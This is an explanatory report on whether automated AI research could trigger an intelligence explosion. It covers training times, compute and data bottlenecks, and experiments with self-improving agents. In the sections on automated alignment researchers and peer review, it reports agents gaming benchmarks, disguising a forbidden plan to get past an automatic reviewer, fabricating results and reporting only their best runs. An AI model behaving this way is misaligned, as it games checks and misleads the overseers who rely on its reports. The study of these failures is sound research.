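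Extra AI researchers can't do much to speed up a training run that has already started. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a researcher at Epoch AI said that recent large runs often took up to 90 days. Runs have also been getting longer, while singular growth requires them to get shorter. In a dataset of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

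Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, for economic reasons. A developer that waits before starting a run can use better chips and algorithms, so very long runs waste money. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives the best length as 1/*g* years, where *g* is the continuous yearly growth rate of whatever improves while the developer waits. With algorithms improving threefold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs would reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

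The formula also implies that training runs would get shorter if algorithmic progress accelerated. The best length would fall to about 4.6 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year, and to about 1.7 months if they improved a thousandfold. Training time would therefore fall much more slowly than efficiency rose. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* found that past runs mostly stayed within such limits, but the evidence did not support Epoch AI's account of how developers choose a length. The formula is therefore more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast.

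### Why release intervals are not generation times

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that new models have taken the lead on the ECI 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

For AI, the generation time runs from when a model starts helping with research to when a successor it helped build does the same. This is different from the seven weeks between new leading models, just as a generation in a large town lasts about thirty years even though births happen every day. Several companies compete for the lead, and each can work on more than one model at once, so a new leader may already have been in training when the previous one came out. In that case, the previous one can't have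 helped design it.

Outsiders can estimate the length of a development cycle only roughly. A cycle that includes pretraining probably takes at least half a year, assuming a three-month training run with experiments before it and some evaluation afterwards. A cycle that repeats only the reinforcement learning could be much shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

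### Shorter runs, or no retraining

Eth and Davidson treat training time as one of two major obstacles to an explosion driven by software, along with the shortage of compute for experiments. They think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

They argue in part that AI can improve without a long training run. Researchers can write better prompts and scaffolds, or fine-tune an existing model with a shorter period of extra training. AI systems might also modify parts of a finished model directly. These methods could produce large gains at first, but Ord's doubt about narrow loops applies to them. Prompts and scaffolds can improve the same model only so far, and nobody has shown that the other methods could replace full retraining indefinitely.

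Companies can also make training runs shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest that if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain to put into a more capable model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they fit into 20 months.

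A company that shortens its runs gives up some capability. Suppose Tarn doubles its algorithmic efficiency in each cycle and makes each run 20% shorter. It uses a factor of 1.25 to save time and has a factor of 1.6 left to make the model more capable. After eight cycles, the part left for capability has grown about 43-fold, compared with 256-fold if Tarn had kept its runs at their original length. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a company might not be able to both shorten its runs and keep the return to research, *r*, above 1.

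Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress. It starts from a rough guess that, without retraining, efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because an AI company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

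The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over research. Forethought also models a sudden takeover, in which AI starts doing all the research when efficiency is already doubling every two to six weeks but training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency reaches infinity in this model:

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
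|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to two and a half times as long if the first training run takes 30 days, and more than three times as long if it takes 100 days. Training runs have been getting longer, so the 100-day case is closer to current practice. The delay would be closer to 20% only if companies started shortening training runs before AI took over the research.

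But efficiency reaches infinity in this model only because retraining can keep getting faster without limit. The model represents one AI system that trains continuously, and better algorithms make each further day of training more valuable. It has no separate training runs and no minimum cycle length, so it can't show whether retraining would prevent singular growth. If cycles do have a minimum length, Ord's result rules out singular growth in all of these cases.

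Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop growth eventually, so their argument needs only a long enough period of acceleration, not singular growth. Shorter training runs could provide that period. The time needed for retraining is therefore a strong objection to an explosion that takes a few weeks, but a weak one to a few years of extremely fast progress. Forethought thinks that with training runs of about three months, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

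### Efficiency and intelligence

Most of these calculations describe what Ord calls a labour explosion, so they may understate what is possible if AI also becomes more intelligent. Tarn might gain more from making its automated researchers better at choosing experiments than from running twice as many of them. Ord points out that economists have not yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't start an intelligence explosion.

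Intelligence is harder to model because it has no agreed scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, depends less on the choice of scale, because the logarithm of the quantity reaches infinity at the same time.

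Some measures can become infinite even if a system's intelligence is limited, though. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's errors, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes at one kind of task. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An AI system with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

Efficiency can also be a misleading measure of progress, because even unlimited computing power might not produce the kind of judgement that AI can't learn from automatic checks. If AI learned to improve that judgement, each cycle could bring a much larger gain than the efficiency models predict. Growth still couldn't become infinite in a finite time unless the cycles kept getting shorter.

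## Whether computing power and data would hold research back

A million automated researchers would still need chips to run their experiments. Jones's equation leaves this out because its only input is research labour. If the number of AI researchers rises fast enough, the equation predicts infinite progress almost at once. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could achieve this in five minutes, since experiments take time to finish and some discoveries can only be made after others.

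### How far labour can replace compute

A company short of chips can try to compensate by designing each experiment more carefully, using smaller models, and dropping weak ideas before running anything. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, the same kind of number that Aghion and colleagues used for the tasks within research. If the elasticity is above one, enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute, but if it is below one, the stock of chips caps research effort.

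Imagine that Tarn, the invented company, replaces its 1,000 researchers with a million equally able AI researchers and buys no chips for experiments. If labour and compute mattered equally at the start, research effort grows by a factor of

(½ + ½ × *n*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *n* is the growth in the number of researchers and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly one, the factor is the square root of *n*.

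| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With an elasticity of 2, Tarn's million researchers do 266 times as much effective research as before. The elasticity might be this high if they could learn what they need from thousands of tiny experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, they do only twice as much as before, and another million researchers would add almost nothing. It might be this low if every idea needed a nearly full-sized training run, so that most of the researchers were waiting for chips.

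Tom Davidson discusses the case of 0.83 in his post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* On that assumption, even unlimited superintelligent labour would make progress only about 30 times faster, but a decade of progress would then take four months. A shortage of compute could therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow the finite kind of explosion that Chan and colleagues describe. However, Tarn's million researchers would reach only about ten times the old pace.

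The elasticity also changes how high the return to research, *r*, must be for progress to accelerate on fixed chips. If the elasticity is above one, *r* must still exceed 1. If it is exactly one, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two thirds of that spending, so *r* would have to be above 3. Their figures, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and compute, imply an *r* of about 0.96 for language models, which falls to about 0.3 once compute stops growing. If the elasticity is below one, growth can't explode unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have caused an explosion without AI.

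### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee.

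In Whitfill and Wu's first model, the two inputs to research are staff and raw compute. Each time pay doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, and their price rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

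Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on how much compute each company used for experiments, which they didn't know. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments had stayed constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

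The results also warrant caution because the headcounts include staff who do no research and some pay figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave similar results, but the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is below one, so even the version that favours an explosion does not do so reliably.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of such data. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest randomly assigning compute to researchers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that do well in small training runs also do well in large ones. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as training a leading model, so few organisations outside the AI companies could run it.

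### Algorithms that depend on scale

Whether small experiments are good enough depends partly on the kind of improvement researchers are looking for. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that pretraining algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most features made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as one with an older design called an LSTM.

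Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes with the LSTM design and with its successor, the Transformer, which most language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute used for leading models in 2023, they estimated that switching to an early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Developers gained another 3.7-fold by dividing compute better between model size and training data, a change that also matters more at larger scales. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of about 3,400-fold.

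The largest model in the experiments had 29 million numerical settings, while leading models have many billions. With an extrapolation this long, a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the result. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. However, Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales.

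Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the small scale of their experiments, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from better hardware in a decade. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from larger training runs. If it did, progress would slow when compute stopped growing. Companies could keep using the Transformer, but they could no longer gain more from it by training larger models. This is another reason estimates of *r* from past progress may be too high for a fixed stock of chips.

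Good ideas can also be harder to recognise when their benefits appear mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became crucial for large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers have to test such an algorithm at many scales to learn how useful it is. Tarn's million researchers could propose such algorithms quickly, but they would still need the computing power to run the large tests.

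Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid self-improvement could continue without more chips if there are enough algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for ones that suit small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. No leading company has tested this, because none has had to stop buying chips.

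### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by pointing out that better algorithms have also reduced the compute experiments need. If Tarn halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. Whitfill and Wu's second version doesn't include this gain, because it measures an experiment's size relative to the compute that goes into the largest model. A more efficient algorithm improves both the experiment and the largest model, but it doesn't let the company run more experiments of the same relative size. The disagreement is therefore about whether a useful experiment has to match the capability of an earlier best model or scale with the compute that goes into the current one.

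Better predictions from small experiments would help in either case. If a model a thousandth of the full size is enough to judge an idea, Tarn can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power of one full training run. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed saving like this doesn't affect whether growth explodes. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep improving their predictions, learning as much from a model a ten-thousandth of the full size, and then from one smaller still. Algorithms that depend on scale are the hardest to judge this way.

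AI might also choose experiments better. If one experiment in 20 at Tarn now leads to an improvement, then with perfect judgement the company would get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. But it could make that gain only once, unless the improvements also kept getting larger.

More efficient inference would also free chips for experiments. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold a year. How much this helps experiments depends on how many chips the AI researchers were using. If they used a fifth of Tarn's research chips, experiments would gain only 25% more chips even if running the AI researchers took no compute at all.

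History gives some support to the optimists. In the comments on his post, Davidson accepts as "pretty compelling" the argument that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This made him more confident that the elasticity is at least 0.83. But he concedes that the argument is weaker if research needs nearly full-size experiments, the case in which Whitfill and Wu also found labour and compute hardest to substitute for each other.

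### How companies divide their compute

Experiments already take most of the compute that companies spend on research and development. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, based on the estimated cost of training its released models and reports of its total compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

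MiniMax and Z.ai have far less compute than the leading American companies and can learn from what those companies publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that both still have to spend heavily on experiments. A company with a supply of good ideas, even copied ones, still needs compute to find out which ones work.

The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the 3:1 ratio of training to research compute that Whitfill and Wu used. The press report may have counted unreleased models as training. A wrong ratio would not by itself change Whitfill and Wu's estimates if it stayed the same from year to year, but the discrepancy shows how little outsiders know about the most important input.

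Total spending has meanwhile grown fast. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cites a projection of $9 billion for 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

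The share of compute that goes to AI agents working inside the companies is the least certain. OpenAI said that the share for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started below 1%, but the statement did not include the current share. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about an intelligence explosion, predicted that a leading company with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate training data. If that is right, then even if running the AI researchers took no compute, putting the savings into experiments would increase the compute for experiments by less than 30%.

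Companies may also find it hard to keep adding chips at the current rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building it even faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects.

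### Data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data might even account for most of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which a new dataset made training ten times as efficient, although most older collections of web text differed by no more than a factor of three. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if data explained most of the progress, because AI researchers can't produce good data just by thinking harder.

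Some kinds of data limit progress more than others. AI can filter bad pages out of the web text used for pretraining, but Cunningham and colleagues think this probably gives a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training may be easier to increase, since AI can write new programming tasks and tests to check the answers. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from such data.

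Generating data works best where a computer can score the result. For other skills, such as research taste, people may still have to supply or grade the examples. Generating data also uses chips, so a company that solves its data problem this way has less compute left for experiments.

However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and others arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that continues, better algorithms would relieve the data shortage.

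### Growth spurts and narrow skills

The temporary spurts of growth that Cunningham and colleagues expect could look like an explosion at first. Suppose a training run at Tarn uses 100 units of compute, with 90 going to work that AI can improve because the results are easy to check, and 10 to work that it can't improve at all. AI halves the compute needed for the first kind of work in six months, and each later halving takes three quarters as long as the one before.

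| Halving | Months taken | Cost of a run afterwards | Gain in overall efficiency per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 55 | 10.5% |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 33 | 12.4% |
| 3rd | 3.4 | 21 | 13.4% |
| 4th | 2.5 | 16 | 12.9% |
| 5th | 1.9 | 13 | 11.0% |
| 6th | 1.4 | 11 | 8.5% |

Progress accelerates for about 14 months and then slows, even though AI is improving the easy work faster than ever. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold unless AI also learns to reduce the other 10 of the original 100 units.

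Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an idea takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as with new architectures. Yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of architecture, from the LSTM to the Transformer. If future progress also depends mainly on rare changes like this, AI would be speeding up the less important part of the work. A spurt could still be large, since it would add to whatever progress people kept making on the rest.

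Acceleration could also last longer but stay narrow, since the feedback only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI solves long-standing mathematical puzzles and makes breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. People outside the AI companies might then notice little change, even as measured progress in algorithms accelerated.

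Narrow skills might not sustain the acceleration for long, though. If research comes to depend on major new ideas, a system that is excellent at tuning existing methods will run out of valuable things to tune. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples or to keep learning while people use them. That would help with the skills for which good data are scarce, and the acceleration could quickly broaden.

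## What AI systems have done in AI research without human direction

AI systems can now carry out a research project from the literature search to the finished paper without human help. The quality of the work varies greatly, depending mostly on whether a computer can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) distinguishes scored tasks from open-ended research. In a scored task, people set a measurable goal, such as training a small model faster, and a program grades every attempt. In open-ended research, someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing. AI systems have beaten skilled people at several scored tasks but have done much worse at open-ended research.

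### Improvement with an automatic score

On a scored task, an AI system can propose a change to a program, have a computer test the changed program, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. Researchers call this hill-climbing because each change the system keeps raises the score, like a step uphill, until no small change raises it further.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the loop to many programs at once. Language models propose new versions, an automatic test scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. According to Kirgis and colleagues, DeepMind reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. AlphaEvolve can change the algorithms, but people choose the problem and supply the test.

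Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies the loop to AI research. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model on a single chip, runs the training, and checks the result. Each trial is short, so the agent can run many. It can't change the objective, which is either the model's training loss (its error in predicting text) or the efficiency of the training. The company Prime Intellect ran a larger search for faster ways to train a small model and reported that its agents beat the human record it used for comparison.

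These agents produce better training methods, and finding such methods is a large part of AI research. However, they test their ideas only on small models, and the gains may not carry over to leading ones. The agents also stay the same, so improving a small model's training code doesn't make them any better at finding further improvements.

### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In an intelligence explosion, the AI system doing the research would itself have to improve. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite all of its own code, including the part that searched for rewrites. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine would make a change only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, a measure of how well it was likely to achieve its goal.

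Such proofs would guarantee that every version was better than the last, as I. J. Good's argument requires, but not that the improvements stayed large or easy to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most of these proofs also can't be produced in practice. For example, a tool for running tests ought to help a programming agent, but it may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

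Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves programming agents, each made of a language model and a scaffold of tools and instructions. An agent can rewrite its scaffold but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

The system keeps an archive of agents and runs for 80 rounds. In each round it selects an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Rewriting a scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that scores better on the test should also be better at improving itself.

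The scores below come from two sets of programming tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to change existing Python projects, and in Polyglot, it has to write new programs in several languages.

| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
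| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

These gains came from practical changes that let later agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before having a model choose the best. The improvement carried over well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from SWE-bench to Polyglot, so the agents had not just adapted to one test. It carried over less well to o3-mini, and the agent developed on Polyglot gained little on SWE-bench.

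Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes to the others. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Progress lasted longer when the improved agents made the changes, which suggests that they had become better at improving agents as well as at passing the test. This is small-scale evidence of recursive self-improvement, even under Yampolskiy's narrow definition, which requires each version to be better at optimising the versions after it.

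A third version had no archive and always modified the latest agent, so one bad change made all the later ones harder. The archive prevents this. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent still scored below the leading commercial systems. The fixed model also limited what any scaffold could achieve. Switching the best agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that people at Anthropic had built, raised its score by nearly ten points without any further search. This fits Ord's expectation that an agent redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model would eventually run out of useful changes.

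People also wrote the rules for keeping and selecting agents, and the agents could not change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also relies on a rule from its designers. The rule guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. A system called Hyperagents gives its agents more freedom by letting them also change the procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

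### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A much larger experiment used the same kind of loop to train models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten common alignment failures to correct, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and deception. Alignment failures are cases where an AI system doesn't behave as its developers intend.

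For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with about two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum.

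The scoring made it harder to succeed by accident. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each. They combined these results using a geometric mean, so a method had to help on every benchmark. A method that achieved 50%, 40% and 0% on three benchmarks would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 30%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

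The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained.

Twenty-eight experienced alignment researchers, given up to eight hours each, also produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

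The comparison favours the agents, though, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of it was luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measured score was typically off by two points in either direction, the highest score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that AI can produce promising methods in numbers that people can't match, rather than as a direct contest.

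The agents also cheated occasionally. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automatic reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from a cheating attempt, but the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

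In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that scores two points higher on the ECI. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A model can therefore do useful work on a stronger successor, at least when people have already specified the faults.

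The agents chose their own methods, but the task was scored, and people selected the faults and benchmarks. Half an hour of training was enough to test an idea. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to research that is hard to check. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work, because each test would take much longer.

### AI papers in peer review

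When a computer can't score a result, one substitute is peer review, in which other researchers decide whether a paper is good enough for a conference or journal. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, became the best-known system to try to pass peer review, and a 2026 paper in *Nature* described it. Its second version comes up with an idea, writes and runs the experiments, and writes the paper, without needing people to supply starting code. It explores different lines of experiment as branches of a tree.

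Sakana submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The company Intology later reported that a paper by its system Zochi had passed review for the main programme of a leading language-research conference. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

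One success in three attempts is weak evidence of research ability, because workshops generally accept work that is more preliminary than what the main conference accepts. Peer review is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the ones that are accepted.

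Reviewers may not notice how a system got its results. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the second version of the AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, both fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. They also ran the same experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. Shah said these problems took "a lot of sleuthing" to find.

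*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more general version of the danger. Some research tasks have no clear criterion for success, so even without deliberate deception, work on them can look convincing and contain serious errors that both people and AI miss. If researchers used that work to decide how to build the next model, they would be confident for no good reason.

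### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions by other researchers, then asked the original authors to review the results. They wanted reviewers who knew the questions well, and the original authors had already spent months on them. They call this method a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers from the internet.

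The agent on the Personas project had to find out whether changes to a language model's numerical settings could control its personality traits separately. The agent on the TabPFN project had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect, without access to the correct answers, when new data made such a model less accurate.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for chips, and internet access. They could use other AI systems to review their drafts.

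The authors rejected both papers, giving Personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and TabPFN 1 ("strong reject"). The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this inference "a huge leap".

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault that a person had to fix was in the software that ran the agents. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would run into errors they couldn't resolve.

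The agents' first ideas were also good. They resembled the ones the original authors had started with, and the reviewers found them interesting. The trouble began when early experiments failed. Kirgis and colleagues identified five types of failure:

- **Poor judgement of the standard.** The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and treated weak negative results as important findings.
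- **Little creativity after a setback.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it.
- **Failure to start again.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never looked for a seventh.
- **Poor use of time and money.** The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
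- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

The researchers then repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find and use a dataset in which the data had really changed, which the Opus agents had hardly done. But like them, it ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new.

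These agents were more honest than the systems Shah tested. Some subordinate agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five cases the researchers found. It started with ambitious claims and abandoned them when the evidence contradicted them.

The study has several weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. One member of the study team had also co-written the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them have publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. They have released expert reviews and agent records so that others can check their interpretation. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not simply report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

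### Research taste

Part of research taste is choosing between existing ideas, which AI does fairly well. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes make better choices about the next step in a project.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs of the automated alignment researchers from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, but the agents' choices were conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, which came from an influential earlier paper. This did little harm because the goal was fixed and a known approach could reach it.

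Finding a new question seems to be harder for AI. In a 12-week experiment that ended in November 2026, a group of 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly on AI. People set the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and designed the experiments. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. The agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

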